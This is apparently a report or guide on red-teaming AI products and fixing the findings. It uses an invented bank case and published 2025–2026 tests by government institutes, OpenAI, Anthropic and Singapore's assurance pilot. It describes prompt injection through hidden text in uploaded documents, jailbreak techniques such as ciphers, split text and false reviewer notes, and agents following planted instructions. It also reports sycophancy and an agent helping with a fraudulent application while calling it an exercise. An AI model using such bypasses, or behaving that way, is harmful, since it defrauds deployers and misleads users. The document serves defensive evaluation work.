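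For the bank's F-15, the complaints handler first has to settle the rule. The bank refunds late-payment charges only in the cases its terms list, so the assistant may quote those cases but may not guess how likely a refund is. The software firm then turns the original question into 50 variations, including some in Polish, with an agreed answer for each. It runs them whenever it changes the instructions or the developer changes the model. If the bank later becomes more generous with refunds, someone has to update the agreed answers, or the test will flag correct replies as failures.

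### The British and US tests of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and the two companies published accounts of the testing on the same day in September. The accounts are unusually informative about fixes.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. Then it combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session, and impersonated the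 user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI's first impression of these flaws is a good reason not to close minor findings too quickly. A team that rates each flaw separately can miss what an attacker could do with two of them together, so the people doing triage should look for combinations before they give any finding the lowest priority. In the bank case, the harmless trick of making the assistant end its reply with a particular word had already led to F-07.

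The British institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off selected safeguards and account bans during the tests. The two teams met about once a week. After each set of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the system and the institute tried again.

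The red-teaming produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to product changes, some to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed settings that let harmful material bypass moderation as input or output. OpenAI also kept the jailbreaks that had defeated its monitors and used them to measure later versions.

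OpenAI reports that the institute judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded, but it had disabled bans for the testers so they could continue.

Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers had versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five types of flaw and what the company did about them.

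| Type of flaw | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| False notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the text, got past the classifiers | Patched |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual checks missed them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection |
| Attackers split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent | Improved the filters |
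| An automated system refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Still using the result to improve safeguards in September 2025 |

Patching the encoded jailbreak would have been quicker than restructuring the safeguards, but other attacks of the same type might still have worked. A deployer can rarely restructure a developer's safeguards, but it can ask the developer whether a repair stops only the reported attack or all attacks that use the same weakness.

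The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose the examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had the deep access they needed, and NIST describes the improvements as concrete, but neither adds technical detail. The only repair time either company gives is one business day, for ordinary security flaws in a product. Neither company gives success rates before and after a repair, so it's hard to tell how much each repair achieved.

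### A system card from 2026

The GPT-5.6 system card, published in July 2026, goes further in linking fixes to outside testers. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. The card doesn't match each finding to its fix, so Anthropic's new classifier for the Amazon bypass is still the clearer example of a specific fix for a named tester's finding.

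The card does give before-and-after figures for one jailbreak that OpenAI found with its own automated tools. The model could complete 83% of a set of hacking tasks when the safeguards didn't block the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first, and on none after further repairs. This is a good result against that attack, but it doesn't show how many other attacks would still work.

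The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI still released the model, with monitoring, continued testing and a team for rapid repairs, and to its credit published the risk that remained.

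Safeguards have improved a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. However, the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Deployers can therefore expect a new model to resist more attacks, but they shouldn't wait for one that resists every attack.

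### Retesting the bank's repairs

The invented bank starts with F-07. The testers upload the original 40 letters again, and the assistant never fetches another customer's record. On its own, this result couldn't rule out a failure rate of 7%. So the dispute-system engineer also reads the new code and sends requests for other customers' records directly to the lookup tool, which refuses them all. This is better evidence than another few hundred letters would be, because it tests the tool without relying on what the model does.

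F-11 is harder because the new filter has to recognise hidden instructions in many forms. The testers upload each of 20 forged receipts ten times before the repair and ten times after it. They also upload 1,000 honest documents to measure over-refusal.

| Test | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forged receipts that opened a false dispute | 18 of 200, or 9% (95% interval about 6–14%) | 2 of 200, or 1% (about 0.3–3.6%) |
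| Honest requests that the assistant refused | 30 of 1,000, or 3% | 70 of 1,000, or 7% |

The improvement is very unlikely to be luck. But both remaining successes came from the same receipt, which worked in two of its ten attempts. A fraudster would send out only that receipt, and if 1,000 customers uploaded it, the assistant might open around 200 false disputes. With so few attempts, the true number could be much lower or higher, but the 1% average success rate greatly understates the risk.

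The 20 receipts also give the filter an advantage, because the software firm studied them while building it. The testing firm's attackers therefore spend a day writing ten new ones, knowing how the filter works. Two of the ten trigger a false dispute at least once, so F-11 stays open even though the filter makes the attack harder.

Over-refusal rose because letters from shops are full of phrases such as "please refund this customer", which the filter misclassifies as instructions to the assistant. If customers upload 5,000 honest documents a month, an increase of four percentage points means about 200 more refusals. The software firm could loosen the filter, but then more forged receipts would get through.

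Developers face the same kind of choice. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 Sol reduced unnecessary refusals of harmless questions about advanced biology from about 8% with GPT-5.5 to 1%, while the share of safe answers to severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI was more cautious in cybersecurity, where Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models but also hindered some harmless users. A single setting would have suited neither field, and the bank may likewise want a stricter filter for receipts that can start a dispute than for letters the assistant only summarises.

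### Release, limit, delay or cancel

In January, before anyone knew the results, the bank agreed on its conditions for launch. It won't release a feature with an open critical finding. High-severity findings must be fixed and pass a retest, while medium and low findings can wait if they have an owner and a due date. Without such rules, people tend to decide in the last week that the remaining problems are acceptable.

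A full release would break the rule on critical findings because of F-11. The software firm expects to finish the confirmation screen on 19 March, so the bank could delay the whole launch by about a month, including a retest. That would be safe, but customers would have to wait for features unrelated to the flaw. Cancelling makes sense when the harm is serious, no repair is expected soon and the product is useless without the dangerous feature, but none of the testers thinks this describes the assistant.

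The bank could also limit what the assistant does or who may use it. Anthropic did both with the model behind Fable 5. It gave the general public a version with strong safeguards and gave a small group of trusted organisations a version with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5. For the invented bank, limiting the assistant's powers makes more sense than limiting the number of users, because even a small launch could include customers of a dishonest shop.

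On Friday 26 February, the bank decides to launch on 1 March without letting the assistant open disputes. The assistant can read a receipt and fill in the form, but a bank employee compares the form with what the customer asked for and opens the dispute. Receipts that the filter rejects go to the same employee, so an honest customer waits a day instead of getting a refusal. When the confirmation screen is ready, the testers will attack it too, under an extension of their agreement, before the bank considers letting the assistant open disputes again.

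Someone still has to accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the repairs. In the bank case, the chief risk officer signs a two-page statement accepting it, for the same reasons that this officer settles disputes about the tests. The statement says that the model can still follow hidden text, that a tired employee may approve a false dispute, and that the team probably hasn't found every flaw in document reading. It also specifies who can switch off uploads at night and schedules a review for 1 June or the developer's next model, whichever comes first.

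The head of mobile banking can't sign because they want the launch to go ahead. The software firm and the developer sign only for the repairs they have promised. The testing firm confirms that the statement describes its findings correctly but doesn't approve the launch, because approving clients' launches may make it harder for the firm to report bad news. The board receives the statement and any written objections.

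### Telling other companies

Other companies may have the same flaw. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks from advanced AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only members could take part. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

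The companies may use what they learn only for safety and security. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, running red-teaming exercises and training to correct known weaknesses. It names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies piloting the scheme. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

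The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but gives no example of one company fixing a flaw that another had found. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

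The agreement doesn't replace reports to the authorities. Sharing under it is voluntary and continuous, while a law may require a company to report a particular incident to a regulator. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing automatically triggers a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but it also serves the companies' interests. Governments still need to hear about serious incidents that companies would prefer to keep among themselves.

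The invented bank isn't a member, so it can't use this channel. The channel isn't meant for refund fraud either, although the developer, if it were a member, might be able to report the hidden-text technique behind F-11 as a vulnerability in advanced models. The bank's most useful step is to contact the software firm directly. The firm sells the same document reader to two other banks, so the chief risk officer asks it to repair their copies as well and to confirm in writing when it has done so.

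## Joint exercises and what they found

Three exercises from 2025 give some idea of what organisations find when they test AI together. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, a network of government institutes tested AI agents in nine languages, and Singapore paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. Most of the models and products were already in use, so the results had less influence over a launch than the invented bank's results will have. They are more useful as evidence of what a second organisation adds to testing.

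### Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models are now out of date. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests.

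The exercise shows that two rivals can agree to examine each other's models and publish what they find. Because the models were already public, it doesn't show what such a test would achieve before release, when a bad result could delay a competitor's product and the testers would learn about its abilities early. The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, since both companies deliberately put the models in difficult situations. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic was "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action", meaning the harmful things a model tends to attempt.

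For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions on forbidden subjects and rewrote each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. An automatic grader scored the replies. Models that reason before answering resisted most of the attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason first, failed more often. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini.

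OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the responses marked as failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models. The grader graded blunt refusals correctly but often misgraded polite redirections, and its errors lowered the Claude models' scores most. In one example, a landlord wanted help to hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but the grader marked Opus 4's response as a failure because it explained how to choose tenants lawfully.

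A developer that grades only its own models might not notice such a bias. Deployers can have the same problem when they change models, because a grader that judged the old model's refusals correctly may misjudge the new one's.

The models also had different weak points. The Claude models were most likely to comply when a harmful request was phrased as a question about history. o3 resisted this better but was vulnerable to encoded text and to several attacks used at once. The Claude models withstood some attacks in rare languages, but apparently only because they didn't understand them. That protection will disappear once a later model learns the language.

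In another test, OpenAI told the models to act as maths tutors who guide a student without giving the answer, and then tried to persuade them to give it. Far-fetched stories, such as telling the tutor it had won an award, mostly failed. The most effective message was a calm one from someone who claimed to be a fellow tutor checking the tutor's methods, which worked on all but one of the models. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity well but tended to accept claims that its rules had changed during the conversation, while o3 had roughly the opposite weakness. In the invented bank case, a tester should therefore pose as a bank employee checking the assistant's work and, separately, as a customer who says the refund rules changed this morning.

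OpenAI left one of its own safeguards out of the tutor comparison. Its models accept a separate set of instructions from the company that builds the product. These instructions raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. The Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI compared all the models without the safeguard. This was fairer to Anthropic, but a deployer choosing between finished products would also have needed the scores with the safeguard.

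The results on false answers depend even more on what the testers count. OpenAI switched off web search for these tests, because models that can search get nearly all of the questions right. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements. But on questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did best on those questions.

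The Claude models' frequent refusals didn't make their remaining answers reliable. On music questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time and got about a quarter of the rest right, so it answered about 5 in 100 correctly. Opus 4 refused 62% of the time and got half of the rest right, or 19 in 100. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. The main difference seems to have been how readily each model guessed. The Claude models would have ranked far ahead of o3 on a test that counted only false statements, but behind it on one that counted only correct answers.

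Anthropic's tests also covered sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users even when they are wrong or in danger. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), neither company found a seriously misaligned model, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* adds that the Claude models were more cautious about misuse but regularly sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. A filter for forbidden subjects would probably miss replies that confirm a delusion, because agreeing with someone isn't a forbidden subject. In simulated tests of deception and sabotage, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

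It is hard to tell what the exercise changed. OpenAI released GPT-5 before publishing the results and reports that the model was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and resisted misuse better. But OpenAI was already working on all of these problems. It says Anthropic's findings support its existing priorities, but doesn't credit any particular improvement to them. It found Anthropic's less familiar scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, useful and suggests that shared testing tools would make future exercises easier. Even a successful exercise doesn't guarantee good relations between the companies. Briefly reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use.

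The design also favoured the Claude models in places. OpenAI's red teamers found one set of attacks by working with particular OpenAI models, then sent exactly the same messages to Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did very well, but nobody had looked for the messages that would work best on them. Any team that reuses another company's attacks should expect inflated scores for the same reason.

### Government institutes test AI agents

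*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The participants were government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, together with the European Commission. It was the network's third joint test, and the members mainly wanted to learn how to test AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The paper identifies the models only by letters.

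Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, Model A and the smaller Model B, each received 156 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as sending money or reading files. In some tasks a malicious user wanted, for example, someone else's chat history. In others an honest user's request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions. The remaining requests were honest but vague or risky, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

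Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were about 99%.

A low pass rate in these figures can mean that an agent was dangerous, incompetent or both, because an agent could fail an honest task simply by being unable to carry it out. That happened in about 30% of the honest tasks in English. The French team recommends reporting each type of task separately. In Hindi, for example, Model B passed 31% of the tasks with malicious users but only 11% of those with hidden instructions, so readers can't see its main weakness from its overall rate of 26%.

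#### Languages and translation

The agents were slightly safer in English overall, but this didn't hold for every model and type of task. Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team reviewed the agents' actions and found that they often started to follow harmful instructions but couldn't use the tools well enough to finish. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. This fits OpenAI's observation about rare languages, so a team should repeat its tests in every language whenever the model changes, including languages where the old model did well.

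The Canadian team also ran a small filter model over the Farsi tasks. It flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information, and the team suggests it as an extra safeguard. But many of the users in these tasks had honest requests, so a filter that flags nearly everything would also stop much of the agent's legitimate work. The team doesn't report the filter's over-refusal rate.

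The tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the tools were much harder. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety. In one Hindi task, an agent caused the same mismatch by translating Hindi names into English. Reviewers of the Farsi version struggled to read right-to-left text mixed with code. The institutes therefore had native speakers check machine translations and adapted some tasks to local life. For example, the Hindi team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with an Indian one.

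In the fictional bank case, the testers should check that a shop has the same name in the Polish letter and in the copy of the dispute system. Otherwise the attack may fail because the assistant can't find the shop, and the team may record the failure as good resistance.

Unrealistic tools caused other errors. Some agents noticed they were in a simulation. One complied with a request to invent a person and apply for a US social security number, then described its work as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused in real life, or it might have been making an excuse, and the test can't establish which. Agents also sometimes copied hidden instructions as ordinary text without treating them as commands. The institutes suspect this is partly because the instructions weren't realistic enough, so some agents may have passed because the attacks were weak.

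#### Grading an agent's actions

Two other models judged what the agents did, and people judged it separately. The better model judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The model judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than people.

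The judges wrongly treated a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. Another common difficulty was partial obedience, where an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass. The invented bank's team has a similar choice about how to score F-07, where the assistant sometimes fetched another customer's record without showing the address. A judge that reads only the final reply would miss such actions, so the institutes also gave their judges the agent's tool calls and written reasoning.

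People also disagreed with each other about whether it was safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The datasets didn't settle this, and the institutes recommend agreeing on such tasks beforehand. They had also learned from the previous exercise to hide the judges' verdicts from the human graders, who might otherwise have followed them. This is one of the few documented cases of a joint exercise improving the next one.

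#### The settings of an agent test

In the hacking strand, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models, E and F, on 119 puzzles in which an agent breaks into a system to find hidden text. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The tests measured what the agents could do and did not assess how well safeguards would stop them. Model E solved about two-thirds of the 79 easier puzzles but about a tenth of the 40 harder ones, and Model F did a little worse on both sets.

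The agents had ten attempts at each puzzle. On the easier set, Model E had mixed results on 39 puzzles and Model F on 45, about half in each case. Five attempts made the average noticeably more certain than one did, but increasing from five to ten helped little. The fraud strand's main results come from a single run per model and language, so any individual pass or failure there could easily be luck.

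Letting the agents write more text didn't help much. Model E used up its text allowance on 81% of the harder puzzles it failed, but doubling the allowance hardly changed its success rate, because it spent much of the extra text repeating itself. The institutes suggest finding the point where a larger allowance stops helping before starting the full test, which is sensible for a team that pays for the text the model writes.

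Model E did clearly worse at high temperatures, which make a model's output more random, while Model F changed little. The paper's closing summary swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F. A joint report has many contributors, so someone needs to compare its summary with the detailed results before anyone acts on it.

The institutes also removed some of the agents' tools to see how the agents would adapt. Without the tool for running Python programs, the agents ran them through the command line, and without the command line, they ran commands through Python. Success rates fell only slightly. Removing a tool therefore does little as a safeguard if another can do the same job.

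Some of the agents' failures were the testers' fault. The records showed signs of technical problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which made four of ten attempts fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Testers would probably have caught these errors under Anthropic's later rule that they must confirm each task is solvable.

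The paper reports no repairs to the models and doesn't name them, so readers can't check whether any were made. The exercise mostly improved the institutes' own methods, as intended.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025, AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's IMDA, began pairing organisations that had deployed generative AI with outside testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore. They tested complete products, including an airport chatbot, a tool for summarising medical reports and an assistant for anti-money-laundering staff. Nine products were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing.

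In at least two cases, the deployer let the testers into a staging environment. Most testers used their own platforms, which worked best when the product had a programming interface. Confidentiality sometimes limited access to data, instructions and even the product.

The deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, which at least 15 of the 17 made a priority, and much less about security. Only seven of the tests included adversarial red teaming. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases. Even a small deployer could manage this much work, but a few hundred cases are too few to rule out rare failures.

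In an essay in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, makes large tests sound more conclusive than they are. According to the essay, about 10,000 prompts can catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take roughly 92,000 attempts.

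#### The airport and the Malaysian chatbot

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, such as social engineering and illegal activities. A model scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The airport's staff and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the work, and the chatbot's developer needed roughly another week to connect the systems.

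Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations with AskMax on each topic to look for false answers, toxic language and over-refusal. It revised its automatic judges three or four times until they matched the airport's criteria. The testers changed their priorities halfway through, after seeing the same patterns recur.

PRISM Eval's tool was mainly for testing models on their own, and AI Verify Foundation says that future tests of complete chatbots would benefit from attacks written for the particular product. The 27,000 prompts may therefore have missed flaws in how AskMax's parts worked together. There was also no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations.

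The plan was to test AskMax, improve it and test it again. This is a good design, but the published account doesn't describe any specific fix or give scores from before or after, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot became safer.

The test of Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot by the software company Fourtitude.ai, better shows how two firms can share the work. Fourtitude.ai worried that a model trained abroad wouldn't understand Malaysian law and customs on race and religion, and the testing firm, AIDX, had trouble finding suitable material. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), Fourtitude.ai supplied 68 test questions, and AIDX applied ten attack methods to each, producing 680 attacks. The exercise took about three weeks, including time to get the systems to work together.

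This division of work would suit the invented bank. Its complaints handler could write 30 questions from memory in an afternoon, and the testing firm could turn them into several hundred attacks, though these would still test only 30 ideas.

AIDX ran the same test cases on the chatbot and on the bare model underneath it, which can show how much the added safeguards help. People reviewed only the high-risk replies with low safety scores, so nobody would have corrected the automatic scoring if it wrongly passed an insulting reply. The published results are disguised, and the account reports no change to the product.

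#### Testing the steps inside a product

The pilot's most practical lesson is to test a product's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. Changi General Hospital's tool extracts facts from medical reports and recommends when to examine a patient again. The testing firm Softserve first checked the recommendations against a medical expert's. It then checked the extracted facts separately, and applied the official guideline to them to see which recommendation they should have led to. If a recommendation is wrong, these extra checks can show whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

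Knowing how a system works internally also helps red-teamers attack it. Checkmate, which runs an online scam-checking service, told the testing firm Advai how each step of its system passed work to the next, and Advai used this to refine its attacks. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) reports that in a test of a productivity assistant, some risks weren't obvious to the testers until they had talked to the deployer.

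#### What followed the pilot

IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see any test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. As a result, the pilot provides evidence about how companies test, but not about how many flaws the testers found or how many the deployers fixed.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes the immediate results. IMDA opened a consultation on voluntary testing guidelines that cover false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial attacks. Participants asked for accreditation of testing firms and for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The pilot provided little evidence of how far testers are from such agreement, because even in the airport case the two firms tested for different things.

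AI Verify Foundation's sandbox has continued the practice of pairing deployers with testers. The foundation expects participants to publish limited details in a set format, but not the results. It shares results with a regulator only if a participant asks and the regulator agrees. A bank can therefore take part without making its weaknesses public. Other banks will learn how it ran the tests but little about what went wrong.

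### Which findings needed more than one organisation

| Finding | Who contributed what | Could one organisation have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| A grader misread the Claude models' polite refusals | OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's models | Mostly, because the models were public |
| The Claude models refused up to 70% of factual questions | OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's models | Yes, Anthropic could have run a similar test |
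| Farsi attacks failed because the agents couldn't finish them | Singapore's test runs and Canada's Farsi speakers | Yes, with Farsi speakers on its staff |
| Faulty puzzles made agents look less capable | Test runs and analysis by six institutes | Yes |
| Knowing how a fact-checker's steps connect led to better attacks | Checkmate's knowledge of its product and Advai's skill | Only a deployer with its own skilled attackers |

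One well-staffed organisation could have made most of these findings. OpenAI needed Anthropic's help to relax the safeguards, but it could have sent most of the same questions to the Claude models as an ordinary customer. The hacking strand depended even less on cooperation, since any of the institutes could have found the misnamed file by reading its own logs. Working together mainly let the institutes divide up a lot of work.

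Language coverage is a stronger reason to involve several organisations. Like IMDA's red-teaming challenges, the fraud strand needed fluent speakers who could tell whether a model had safely refused a request or misunderstood it. A single institute could hire speakers of nine languages, but that would be expensive, and the institute would have to know in advance which languages it needed.

A second organisation can also make a finding more believable. OpenAI corrected its own grader in a way that helped a competitor, so readers have less reason to suspect the correction than if it had raised OpenAI's own scores. OpenAI had already concluded on its own that its reasoning models were the more robust ones, and it values Anthropic's tests as outside confirmation.

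Cooperation seems to matter most in tests of finished products, where one firm knows how to attack and another knows the business. Finding F-07 in the invented bank case is an example. The testing firm discovered that the assistant followed instructions hidden in letters, but the complaints handler knew why a leaked address could be dangerous, and the dispute-system engineer knew that the same tool also returned a customer's payments.

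## How to tell whether the exercise was good enough

Most people who rely on a red-teaming exercise, such as board members, regulators and customers, weren't there and usually see only a report. A well-written report can describe a poor exercise. These readers can't repeat the tests, but they can spot many signs of a bad exercise without technical training.

### Common failures and their signs

An exercise can fail if the organisation under test decides what the team may attack. A product manager who is worried about one feature can exclude it, and the report will still be accurate about everything else. The sign of this is a report that lists what the team tested but not what the organisation excluded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, with auditors choosing their own measures instead of confirming the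 ones a company has picked.

If nearly all the findings fall into one or two categories of harm that are easy to produce, the testers may have had too little time to explore the others. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and four colleagues, examined six early exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Some testers with a fixed amount of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so the harder kinds may have gone completely untested. If the team was still finding serious flaws on the final afternoon, it probably ran out of time before finding them all.

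Products also change after the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If a report has no version number, or the software changed after the last test, customers may be getting a version that the red team never tested.

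Findings that nobody is responsible for fixing are easy to spot, because the report recommends repairs but gives no names or dates. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" if the organisation doesn't track the problems, fix them in order of risk, and check that the fixes cause no new ones. They don't expect the organisation to fix every flaw, but somebody has to have decided to accept those that remain.

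Selective publication is harder to detect. Organisers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six early exercises, and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one. There was no standard for what to disclose. Some secrecy is justified, since a working attack helps criminals, but a company can give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. One warning sign is a report that gives percentages for some risks and only anecdotes for others. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking for a reason whenever a company withholds or delays a detail. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to everyone else. A customer who gets the summary should at least be able to find out who has read the full report.

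Testers may also depend on the client for their next contract. The invented bank's fixed fee removes only part of that pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and jobs in the industry. If the report doesn't mention money, the reader should ask about it. A dependent firm's harsh findings are still believable, because it had a reason to leave them out, but its clean results deserve less trust.

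### The charge of security theatre

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues criticised AI red teaming as security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They had examined the six exercises, the research literature and public comments to NIST, and held a workshop with experts. They objected that companies and officials offered red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety when nobody agreed on what it was. They didn't call it useless, and accepted that companies might be doing it well in private.

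The US executive order of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as structured testing to find flaws, but it didn't specify which flaws to look for, who should take part, or what should happen to the results. A company that spent an afternoon testing its model with interns could therefore claim to have red-teamed it as truthfully as one that spent six months testing with chemists.

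One reply is that an exercise that changes the product isn't just for show, whatever the company says about it in public, and red teaming does lead to such changes. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards after the British and American tests.

Some vagueness in the method is also unavoidable, because a team that knew exactly which flaws to look for, and how, would be running a benchmark. But the organisers can still state in advance which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, and report afterwards what they found.

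*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* ends with a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Developers now answer many of the earlier ones. For example, the accounts of the British and American tests in 2025 describe the versions, the safeguards and the testers' access in some detail. Developers still give little detail on the later questions, about whether the repairs worked and who is accountable for them. The repairs that OpenAI mentions in its card for GPT-5.6 may be excellent, but readers have to rely on the company's own account of them.

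The criticism applies much less to red teaming used to find and fix problems than to red teaming used to reassure the public. A board member should give little weight to the claim "we red-teamed the system" until it comes with an account of what the exercise covered and a list of what was fixed.

### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams now focus too much on getting models to misbehave, and have forgotten that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan. A team that arrives when the product is finished can't easily ask whether the product was a good idea. The researchers propose keeping the narrower attacks on the model, but also red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

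At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, whom the product might harm, and what it must never do. The invented bank skipped this stage and spent weeks defending an assistant that could open disputes, then discovered in the last week of February that an employee could open them instead. If somebody had asked in the autumn what customers would lose by waiting a day, the software firm might never have built the feature.

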